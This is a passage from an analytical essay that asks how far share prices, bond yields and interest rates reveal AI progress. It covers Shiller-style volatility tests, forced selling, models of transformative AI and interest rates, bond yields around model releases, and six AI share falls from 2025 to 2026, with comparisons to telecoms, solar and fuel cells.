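as long as r is greater than g. A share that will pay $3 next year, with growth of 5% and a discount rate of 8%, is worth 3/0.03, or $100. If the discount rate rises to 8.5%, the share is worth 3/0.035, or $85.71. The price has fallen by about 14%, although nobody expects the company to earn a cent less. A cut in expected growth from 5% to 4.5% would have produced exactly the same price, so the size of the fall doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

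The discount rate consists of the return on safe government bonds plus a premium for risk. It can rise because a central bank raises interest rates, because governments borrow more, or because investors have become more nervous. The damage is greatest for companies that investors expect to grow fast:

| Expected growth | Price per $1 of payout at 8% | At 8.5% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12.50 | $11.76 | 6% |
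| 2% | $16.67 | $15.38 | 8% |
| 5% | $33.33 | $28.57 | 14% |
| 6% | $50.00 | $40.00 | 20% |
| 7% | $100.00 | $66.67 | 33% |

In the $100 example, about $75 of the price comes from payments more than ten years away. If the company paid nothing next year and everything else stayed the same, the price would fall by less than $3. The price therefore falls sharply only if investors change their minds about many years of profits, or about the discount rate. No company grows at a constant rate forever, but more realistic versions of the formula are also very sensitive to distant profits.

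### How much is news about profits

*Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (Shiller, 1981) presents a well-known test of whether share prices follow profits. If a share's price is the best available forecast of the value of its later dividends, then that value equals the price plus a forecasting error. The error must be unrelated to the price, or investors could use the price to improve the forecast. The variance of the value is then the variance of the price plus the variance of the error, so prices should vary less than the value of later dividends. Econlib compares this to the weather, where actual temperatures vary more than forecasts do.

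In about a century of American data, Shiller found that share prices swung widely around the value of later dividends, which followed a smooth path. He estimated that prices were five to thirteen times as volatile as news about dividends could justify. In a version of the comparison that runs to 1991, the main index, adjusted for inflation, was sometimes more than twice the value that later dividends justified and sometimes less than half.

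The basic test assumes a constant discount rate. Shiller also calculated that real interest rates would have had to move far more than they seem to have moved to explain the swings in share prices. Critics objected that managers deliberately keep dividends smooth, and that even a century contains few independent booms and crashes. Anghel and Caraiani's 2021 reappraisal, *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, supports a weaker form of Shiller's result.

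John Campbell and Shiller tested the same idea differently in 1988. They found that earnings averaged over many years helped to predict the value of future dividends even when they took prices into account, which shouldn't happen if prices already include everything in companies' published accounts. When prices were high compared with average earnings, the following years tended to bring low returns rather than fast profit growth.

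Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, had difficulty explaining more than a third of the variation in market returns with economic news. Major political and world events had fairly small effects, and many of the largest market moves came on days with no identifiable major news. Cornell (2013), in *What Moves Stock Prices*, repeated the exercise with later data. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, he concluded that the mystery had deepened because the unexplained moves had grown larger.

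Newspapers nevertheless report reasons for market moves. Baker, Bloom and colleagues, in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps*, used next-day newspaper accounts to classify 6,200 large daily jumps in 16 countries. In every country, the newspapers attributed a larger share of upward jumps than of downward ones to news about policy, mostly monetary policy and government spending. These accounts are a useful record of what journalists believed, but a journalist who has to explain a fall by the evening may choose the week's most prominent worry. A headline that attributes a fall to fears about AI is therefore weak evidence that news about AI caused it.

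The results are different for single companies. In *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?*, Vuolteenaho (2002) used a statistical model to divide each company's returns into news about its future cash flows and changes in the return that investors require. For a typical share, the variance of the cash-flow news was more than twice the variance of the changes in required returns. But cash-flow news largely cancels out across companies, while changes in required returns affect most shares at once.

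Suppose cash-flow news contributes 2 to the variance of each share's return, changes in required returns contribute 1, and an index contains 100 equally weighted companies. If cash-flow news is independent across companies, its variance in the index is only 0.02, while the variance from required returns, which all the companies share, is still 1. Cash-flow news then accounts for two thirds of the variance in a single share but only 2% of the variance in the index. AI companies have suppliers and customers in common, so their cash-flow news doesn't cancel out so completely. With a correlation of 0.2 between companies, it would account for about 29% of the index's variance. A fall in one company's shares compared with its rivals' is therefore better evidence about its business than a fall in the Nasdaq 100 is about the AI industry.

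### Forced selling

Investors sometimes sell a share without having changed their opinion of the company. Suppose a fund has $100 of its clients' money, borrows another $100, and buys $200 of AI shares. Its lender requires the fund's stake, meaning its holdings minus its debt, to be at least half the value of the holdings. If the shares fall by 20%, the holdings are worth $160 and the fund's stake is $60. To get back to half, the fund must sell $40 of shares, a quarter of its remaining holdings, and use the money to repay part of the loan. Its sales push the price down further, and other funds with similar loans may then have to sell too.

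When a share price falls too far, better-informed investors could profit by buying, which economists call arbitrage. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explain why these investors may not correct the price. Most of them manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. If a manager buys cheap shares that then get cheaper, the clients can't tell whether the manager is wrong or early. Some withdraw their money, so the manager has to sell when the shares are the best bargain.

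Betting against an overpriced share is risky. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less, but may run out of money if the price doubles before it falls. Prices can therefore stay too high for years, and a sharp fall may correct an old mistake without any new information about the company.

### Better models and lower profits

Even if share prices followed expected profits perfectly, they would be a poor measure of what models can do. Suppose a developer charges $1 for a task that costs it 40 cents to run, earning 60 cents. Better methods then cut the cost to 20 cents for every developer, and competition brings the price down to 25 cents. The developer now earns 5 cents a task and needs twelve times as many tasks to make the same profit. Its shares may well fall even though its models have improved.

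Innovators usually keep only part of the benefit of their inventions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total benefit of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls fast, so a developer can probably charge a high price for a new ability only briefly. Developers also have to keep paying for the next model.

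Customers may not profit quickly either. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the proportion reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may need time to reorganise their work, or competition may force them to pass their savings on. Either way, adoption can rise by half without a matching change in the profits that support share prices.

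Profits are also spread unevenly along the supply chain. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has more than doubled in a year, while Amazon, which buys its chips, is spending more than its operations bring in. The same news can therefore be good for one AI company and bad for another. The table shows which way I would expect share prices to move in four cases, all else being equal.

| News | Chipmakers | Cloud companies | Model developers | Software firms |
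|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer releases a much better coding model | Up, if people use AI more | Up for the company that hosts it | Up for that developer, down for its rivals | Down, if customers can write their own programs |
| A free model matches the best paid ones | Up, if cheaper AI attracts enough use | Up, if they can rent it out profitably | Down | Up, if they build it into their products |
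| A new method cuts the compute per answer to a tenth | Down, unless use grows more than tenfold | Lower costs, but less demand for existing data centres | Up, until rivals copy it | Up |
| Developers agree to delay larger training runs | Down | Down | Lower spending now, but later products | Up, if they feared being replaced |

If the new method in the third row led people to ask five times as many questions, demand for chips would halve. If they asked 20 times as many, it would double. Even if everyone agreed that the method worked, the chipmaker's share price would depend on investors' guesses about how customers will behave. An investor who saw only that chip shares had fallen couldn't tell whether AI research had gone badly or very well.

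### What prices can reveal

Prices can still contain information that no single person has. Engineers, suppliers, customers and rivals each know something about a company, and anyone who trades on that knowledge moves the price a little. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin (2003) studied how the shares of its four main contractors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Rockwell International and Morton Thiokol, responded. All four fell at first, but so many people tried to sell Morton Thiokol that the stock exchange suspended trading in it. By the end of the day it had fallen almost 12%, and the others only about 2% to 3%.

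Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. No public announcement blamed the company that day, and the presidential commission took more than four months to report that a seal in one of the boosters had failed. Maloney and Mulherin looked for signs that insiders had sold shares and found none, so it isn't clear how the information affected the price.

In another case, from 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium, when that was still a secret. His employer, the RAND Corporation, destroyed the paper. When Joseph Newhard reconstructed the study in 2014, he found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen by 28% in March 1954, the month of the first test with that fuel.

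Stories like these are well known because the market turned out to be right, and nobody has collected the cases in which it picked the wrong company. A random choice among four contractors would have been right one time in four. But Morton Thiokol's shares fell so much further and faster than the others' that luck is an unconvincing explanation.

Larger samples also suggest that older studies missed some of the connection between prices and news. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, used software to pick out relevant news and classify it as good or bad. Share prices followed this news much more closely than earlier research had suggested. Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee (2015), in *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices*, also find that news about fundamentals largely drives prices, through investors' forecasts of dividends and interest rates.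 They don't assume that a rational investor makes those forecasts by one fixed rule. They argue that Shiller refuted a particular theory of expectations rather than the idea that investors price future dividends.

A large move on a day without news can also be rational. *Rational Asset Price Movements Without News* (1993) shows how trading can reveal information. Suppose many investors have each noticed a small sign of trouble but don't know how much the others know. When some of them sell and the price falls further than expected, the rest learn that the worry is common and sell too. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of the crash of October 1987, which no single announcement seemed large enough to have caused.

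This is a reason to take some price movements seriously as evidence about AI. If a large training run failed and the developer cancelled orders, its suppliers' employees would know before the public did, and one supplier's shares might fall much further than its competitors'. The Challenger case was unusually favourable, though, because only four companies were suspected, each was responsible for a known part of the shuttle, and the fault was certain to cost one of them money. Whether pretraining loss will keep falling has no such direct link to one company's profits.

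### Interest rates and the arrival of advanced AI

Some economists have looked to financial markets for a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that share prices are a bad guide to when it will come. If advanced AI killed everyone, shares would be worth nothing. If it went well, a government might seize the profits, or the company that built it might not be listed on a stock exchange.

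They also point out that faster growth raises the discount rate. In the pricing formula, if growth rises from 5% to 15% and the discount rate from 8% to 18%, the difference between them is still three percentage points, so the price doesn't change.

Chow and colleagues propose real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, as a better guide. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand higher rates. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. Both hopes and fears about AI should therefore push rates up. In the simplest model, the real rate is

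r = ρ + g/σ

where ρ is people's impatience, including any risk that they won't survive, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing they are to let their consumption vary over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. The growth of 30% a year by which Chow and colleagues define successful transformative AI gives 31%.

In data from several countries, real interest rates rose by about half a percentage point on average for each extra point of expected growth, though expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in rates. The comparison of consecutive surveys excluded changes in expected growth of more than half a point, so applying the result to a rise of 29 points is an enormous extrapolation. The evidence cited for the effect of danger comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, for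 example, people saved more.

In the original post from January 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations did not yet show in interest rates.

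Low long-term interest rates are weaker evidence against explosive growth than they may seem. A safe bond is most valuable to its owner in a future where people are poor, so its price depends mainly on the futures without explosive growth. The next table uses the same model and assumes that consumption grows by either 1% or 30% a year for the next 30 years.

| Chance that growth is 30% | 30-year real interest rate |
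|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 31.0% |

A 30-year interest rate of 3% would be compatible with a one-in-four chance of explosive growth. A chance of extinction during the period would affect the rate in almost the same way. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth nearly certain. But they can't be used to distinguish a 10% chance from none, because a 10% chance would move rates by only 0.4 points, and many other things move them that much.

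It is disputed whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, extra money may stay valuable to them however rich they are, and they will keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and add that rates could also fall if AI made the future much more uncertain.

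*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which people differ in how much they gain from AI that automates most work. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors require from shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In another model, where households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Any date for transformative AI inferred from bond prices therefore depends on the choice of model. A common practical objection is that few bond traders think about transformative AI at all.

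### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether bond investors react to AI by measuring how yields on US government bonds changed when new models came out. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it and holds it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

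Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. To check whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of so large a movement by chance was about 4%, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the probability was 13%.

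They then divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer, and for 13 it moved further away. The fall in yields was concentrated around the first group. A change at least that large would occur by chance 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. Yields showed no statistically significant change around the other 13 releases.

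The simple prediction is the opposite, that faster AI progress raises rates. In a basic model with one typical investor, the average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points of annual growth. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, so they turn to other explanations.

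One theory of why bond yields fell after good news about AI is that AI moves wealth towards people who own shares, while people who buy safe bonds expect to do worse and so save more. Another is that the wealthy gain most and save much of their gain, which increases the demand for bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. Safer debt should also have lowered the price of insurance against an American default, but Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear pattern in that price. None of these theories explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases contained some good news, since the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around them on average.

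The result has survived several checks. An earlier version of the study, which MIT Sloan describes, covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, and when Andrews and Farboodi examined the 2025 releases separately, they found an effect in the same direction. Removing any one release made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing certain sets of two or three releases could make the result statistically insignificant, but not reverse it. The releases are also so close together that their windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, in a period of only about 800, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how overlapping effects add up.

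The kind of model seems to matter too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that yields fell around releases of models that developers keep private, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This may be because investors care about who profits from AI as well as how good it is, but comparing the two kinds splits an already small sample.

I think the study makes it likely that some bond investors respond to AI news, but it doesn't show what they expect. It is less informative about shares. The S&P 500 and Nvidia showed no clear movement around either group of releases, apart from brief periods early in the window. If Nvidia's shares move about 3% on a typical day, they move roughly 23% over 61 trading days. Averaging 17 releases still leaves chance variation of about 6%, so a real effect of 5% could easily have gone unnoticed. Even a clear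 rise would have left open whether investors expected larger profits or had become willing to accept a lower return, which is why Andrews and Farboodi concentrated on bonds.

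## Falls in AI shares since 2025 and what the models did next

If investors could foresee a slowdown in AI progress, AI shares would tend to fall before it. Six well-known falls since January 2025 provide a small test. Models kept improving after the first five, and some of the falls happened because AI was better or cheaper than investors had expected. The sixth ended on 20 November 2026, too recently to judge.

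### A cheap model from China

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. A week earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run for V3, R1's base model, cost about $5.6 million. Investors reasoned that if strong models were so cheap to build, developers might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

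The shares fell because research had gone well. DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 in December and released R1 on 20 January, but the shares didn't fall until its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. A forecaster who followed the technical papers would have known the important facts before the price moved.

Progress didn't slow in the following months. GPT-5, released that August, had more than three times the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. The fear about chips was also wrong, at least for that year. Cloud companies raised their spending, and Nvidia's shares reached a new record in June.

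### Nvidia's flat half-year

In *Sam Altman and the day Nvidia’s meteoric rise came to an end*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Nvidia's rise depended on the belief that scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence, and that GPT-5 destroyed this belief. He dates the end of the rise to 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. Nvidia's shares had risen more than tenfold since the launch of ChatGPT, but they traded at about $181 that day and $177 six months later. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell from $129 to $89, and Oracle from $250 to $150.

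Nvidia's share price is poor evidence for this. If a company grows exactly as investors expect and pays almost no dividend, its shares should rise at about the discount rate. At 8% a year, that is about 4% in six months. Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, about six percentage points worse. But if they move 3% on a typical day, chance alone would typically move them by about 34% over 125 trading days, far more than that gap. They also weren't flat in between, closing at $207 in late October, almost three months after GPT-5 came out.

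The falls at CoreWeave and Oracle are larger, but Marcus himself offers explanations unrelated to scaling. He thinks many companies can build roughly the same model, which leads to price wars, and that the industry relies too much on circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. In a footnote, he adds that some investors were leaving traditional software companies for fear that Anthropic would replace their products. So some investors were selling technology shares because they thought the models were too weak, and others because they thought the models were too strong.

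Marcus had a point about pretraining, since OpenAI's loss barely improved in the second half of 2025. But the models' abilities did improve, and Claude Opus 4.6, released the same week as his essay, had more than three times GPT-5's time horizon. According to METR's fit, OpenAI's loss also began to fall much faster in the month his essay came out.

Marcus guessed that these shares would fall further. Nvidia's shares instead rose to a record of about $243 in October 2026, according to trend's *US-Börsen tiefrot*, before falling to about $126 in November. He was eventually right about the price, but by then Nvidia had lost its chief executive and faced a reported accounting inquiry.

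### Software shares in February 2026

The fear in Marcus's footnote had just caused a sharp fall in some software shares. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its office assistant, Claude Cowork, to particular kinds of work, including routine legal tasks. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and shares in the legal-documents company LegalZoom fell nearly 20%. Investors worried that customers would use Claude instead of paying for specialised software.

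This fall is only mild evidence that AI was becoming more useful, because the plug-ins mainly gave an existing model instructions and connections to other programs. Within days, Anthropic also released a stronger model, Opus 4.6, and in April it released the even stronger Mythos Preview.

The damage to software companies is harder to assess. ServiceNow's shares fell by 27% on 29 October after weak quarterly results, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Intuit's fell by almost 13% on 20 November after it cut its revenue forecast. Either company may have lost business to AI, but weak results or a lower forecast don't show that it did.

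The episode also makes technology indexes harder to interpret. An index with both chipmakers and software companies could fall after a breakthrough if the software companies lost more than the chipmakers gained.

### Chips and memory in summer 2026

In *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?* (2026), the writer Tomas Pueyo recorded how far chip companies' shares had fallen from their peaks that summer. Intel was down 36%, the memory maker Micron 32%, Broadcom 19%, AMD 18% and Nvidia 15%. South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, also fell heavily because SK Hynix and Samsung make up about half of it. A 40% fall in those two companies' shares would lower the index by about 20% even if no other share moved.

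Part of the Korean fall came from forced selling by small investors who had borrowed to buy shares. The KOSPI had doubled in the first half of 2026, then lost half its value by 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia shares soar 31% as Jensen Huang's return sparks Wall Street rally*. That left the index about where it started the year.

Pueyo also found reasons to doubt future profits. For the first time, Google had spent more cash than it took in. Kimi, a free Chinese model, had beaten the leading paid models in one coding evaluation, though it seemed a few months behind on other measures. According to the bank UBS, 60% of large companies were cutting their spending on AI because it had risen so fast. Such cuts can still leave spending far above what was planned. A company that spent ten times its planned amount and then cut its bill by a fifth would still be spending eight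 times that amount.

Only Kimi's success was news about what models can do, and it was good news. The best frontier models also kept improving. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 doubled between July and September with the same harness. Most of the chip shares had recovered from their lowest prices by the time Pueyo wrote.

### The call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development of more powerful models, and Altman supported him. On Monday morning, shares in chip companies fell and shares in several big chip buyers rose. Nvidia fell by more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell fell by 5% to 6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Among the buyers, Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, while Amazon fell by about 1.6%.

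Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the difference by saying that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the income from those they already had. Suppose a cloud company generates $100 billion of cash from its operations and spends $110 billion on new capacity. If it halves that spending, its free cash flow rises from minus $10 billion to $45 billion, but its suppliers lose $55 billion of sales. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no developer had announced a halt to training.

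Oil also rose above $108 a barrel that morning, the yield on ten-year American government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected another rise in interest rates. All three would normally hurt Alphabet and Microsoft as well as Nvidia, so they explain the general gloom better than the opposite moves of the two groups. The figures are morning prices, so the gap between the groups could have changed by the close.

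The call for a slowdown followed alarming demonstrations of the models' hacking skills, so chip shares fell partly because AI had become capable enough to worry its developers. Nvidia's shares reached their record high three weeks later, and the loss of Anthropic's internal models continued to decrease.

### From record to rout

The decline that began after 6 October 2026 was much larger. By 20 November, Nvidia had lost 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Chipmakers as a group had been falling for longer, and the main index of American chip shares was 43% below its June peak, according to the Financial Times, cited in LB.ua's *Акції американських технологічних компаній упали після IPO Anthropic* (2026).

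Company results drove an early part of the fall. On 30 October, the Nasdaq 100 lost about 4% after several technology companies reported earnings. Intel's shares fell more than 30% that day. The company had forecast weak sales, partly because an explosion at its factory in Israel would cost it about $600 million in revenue.

The worst week ended on 20 November, with the Nasdaq 100 down 10.4%. Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Worst Week Since 2020, S&P 500 In Correction Territory* gives losses of 7.5% for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, and 17% to 18% for two funds that hold chip shares. Nvidia lost almost 23%. Roughly 7.5 points of that fall were common to the whole market, about another ten were common to chipmakers, and the remaining five or so were specific to Nvidia. This probably understates the part specific to Nvidia, because its troubles also hurt its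 suppliers and customers, and chip funds usually hold its shares.

#### Trouble at Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life raised questions about security and chip exports to China. Eight days later, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, was examining the company's accounting. Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 6% that day before the report, according to ynet's *נגמרה החגיגה* (2026), and they closed down 14%.

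The company's sales gave investors no obvious reason to sell. That same week, Nvidia reported strong results and raised its revenue forecast for 2027.

The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, under pressure from President Trump. Nvidia's shares rose by 31.5%, their biggest daily gain since 2003, according to CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO*. This one decision about who ran the company more than reversed the previous week's 23% fall, leaving the price about 1% higher than before that fall. Nvidia was still about 31% below its price on 6 October.

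Investors seem to have been responding to Huang's return rather than to the loss figures OpenAI had published the day before. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) attributes the rally to his return and reports that AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, rose only 6.9%. News that pretraining was going well should have helped both companies.

#### Interest rates, politics and borrowing

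Changes in bond yields don't match the timing of the fall, though yields near 5% did make future profits less valuable. The ten-year yield reached 5% in mid-September, three weeks before Nvidia's shares hit their record high. On 20 November, it fell to about 4.93% as investors bought government bonds for safety. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that it was back up to 5.08% on 2 December, and by then the S&P 500 was 7% above its November low. Investors may still have demanded a higher return for taking risks. CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year* reports that the VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to move, rose by 86% in the worst week.

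The midterm elections had a more direct connection to AI. Democrats made large gains, and voters backed pauses in data-centre construction. If states block new sites, compute will grow more slowly, and later models may be weaker than they would have been. The results were therefore relevant to the supply of compute, one of the premises of the scaling argument, but not to how much a given amount of compute can achieve.

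Investors also doubted that AI companies would earn enough to repay their debts, and circular financing made the demand for chips hard to judge. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion even though none of the money came from an outside customer. These doubts can be justified even if every new model is better than the last.

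None of these reported causes was a failed training run or a disappointing model. The closest was a series of outages at banks, airlines and technology companies that began on 12 November. Many people blamed AI for them, according to The New Republic. If AI did cause the outages, they are evidence that it can be unreliable or dangerous, but not that it has stopped improving. Some investors may have doubted the models without saying so to journalists. But if such doubts had caused most of Nvidia's fall that week, its recovery when Huang returned would be hard to explain.

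#### Anthropic's listing

Investors can now buy shares in a frontier model developer, which should eventually make prices more informative about the models. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $93.5 billion, the largest listing ever. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* reports that its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. They fell to $88.91 the next day and slipped again on 23 November, while most AI shares were rising sharply. *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) reports that they closed at $81.91 on 24 November.

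The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that Facebook fell below its offer price on its second trading day in 2012, and that an early fall is not a reliable guide to later performance. Anthropic was also expensive, at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, so investors were relying on years of rapid growth. Its revenue growth had slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second. If these are quarter-on-quarter figures, even the slower rate would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year.

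By 1 December, the shares had risen for four trading days in a row to $110.76, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). They were 35% above their close on 24 November, which added roughly half a trillion dollars to the company's value. The rise continued even though Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model. The timing of that model therefore can't have been the main thing investors were pricing that week.

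#### OpenAI's flat revenue

The news on 4 December came closest to a judgement on a model. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had received a muted response. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. In September, however, Axios had cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion. Either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things, so the lack of growth is less certain than the headlines suggested.

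Shares in companies that depend on OpenAI fell sharply. Oracle lost 9.5% and CoreWeave lost 12.2%, while Anthropic rose by 4.1%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted there, thinks customers are moving between developers rather than giving up on AI, and Anthropic's rise while the others fell supports his view. Nvidia fell by 7.8%, but it was also expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

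GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest pretraining loss of any model OpenAI has released, yet it apparently added little to revenue. Customers may have found it less useful than its test scores implied, as Mowshowitz did, or they may have preferred Anthropic's products. This is a reason to doubt that lower loss always brings abilities people will pay for, but it isn't evidence that loss has stopped falling.

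At the close on 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record and 4% up on the year. On 1 December, Nvidia was about 34% below its record close, and after that week's losses it was roughly 40% below.

### The six episodes compared

The table sorts each episode by its main reported cause, although most had several.

| Episode | Size of the fall | Main cause | What the models did next |
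|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Nvidia down 17% in a day | A better and cheaper model | Time horizon rose from 1 to 3.6 hours by August |
| Nvidia's flat half-year, August 2025 to February 2026 | Nvidia down 2%, Oracle down 40% | Doubts about profit | OpenAI's loss began to fall faster |
| Software, February 2026 | Thomson Reuters down about 16% in a day | Better AI products | Time horizon reached at least 16 hours in April |
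| Chips and memory, summer 2026 | Micron down 32%, Nvidia down 15% from their peaks | Doubts about profit, and forced selling | Best ARC-AGI-3 score doubled by September |
| Call to slow down, September 2026 | Nvidia down over 3% in a morning | Models that alarmed their developers | Loss of Anthropic's internal models kept falling |
| Decline of October and November 2026 | Nvidia down 47.5% | Events at Nvidia, and doubts about profit | Too early to tell |

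Interest rates contributed to the last two of the six falls but were not the main cause of any. This is partly because a fall that everyone attributes to interest rates doesn't become famous as a fall in AI shares.

### Telecoms, solar panels and fuel cells

Investors have misjudged other new technologies, and for those we know what happened over the following decade. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies built far more capacity than they could sell. A Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, which Croucher cites, describes how their capital spending rose sharply and many bankruptcies followed. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

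The companies overestimated demand. People in the industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is almost 13-fold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. Traffic was still growing fast, but engineers kept increasing the amount of data that one fibre could carry, which made the glut worse because companies needed fewer new cables.

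Solar power is an even clearer example of a good technology that was a bad investment. Shares in First Solar, an American panel maker, fell from about $311 in May 2008 to less than $12 in June 2012. Over the same period, the price of panels fell from about $4 per watt to less than $1, and the world's solar capacity rose roughly sixfold. Chinese manufacturers had expanded enormously, and European governments had cut subsidies. Cheap panels helped people who wanted solar power but ruined many of the companies that made them. Pueyo expects China to do the same with AI models.

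Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen, may be the best example of a technology that disappointed, as a fall in share prices had suggested it would. Plug Power, an American maker of fuel cells, sold its first shares at $15 in 1999. They passed $150 in early 2000 and were below $10 by the end of 2002. Daimler had planned to sell fuel-cell cars by 2004, but Toyota didn't launch its own, the Mirai, until the end of 2014, and such cars are still rare.

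But the fall doesn't show that investors had noticed the technical problem, because nearly all technology shares collapsed in those years. Amazon and Corning, which made optical fibre, also lost more than 90% of their value, though their technologies worked.

Fuel cells also improved. The US Department of Energy estimated that a car's fuel-cell system, if mass-produced, would have cost $275 per kilowatt in 2002 and about $50 a decade later. But the cars still lacked filling stations, and the technology fell short of its makers' promises and improved more slowly than batteries, its main rival. AI could likewise disappoint investors while its measured abilities continue to rise.

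### What a few chosen cases can show

Each episode is on this list because its price movement became well known, so the list is not a random sample. It leaves out a large fall in April 2025, when new American tariffs shook markets around the world. It also leaves out times when bad news about models did not cause a fall. For example, Nvidia's shares reached a record in January 2025, two months after the press reports about Orion and other disappointing models.

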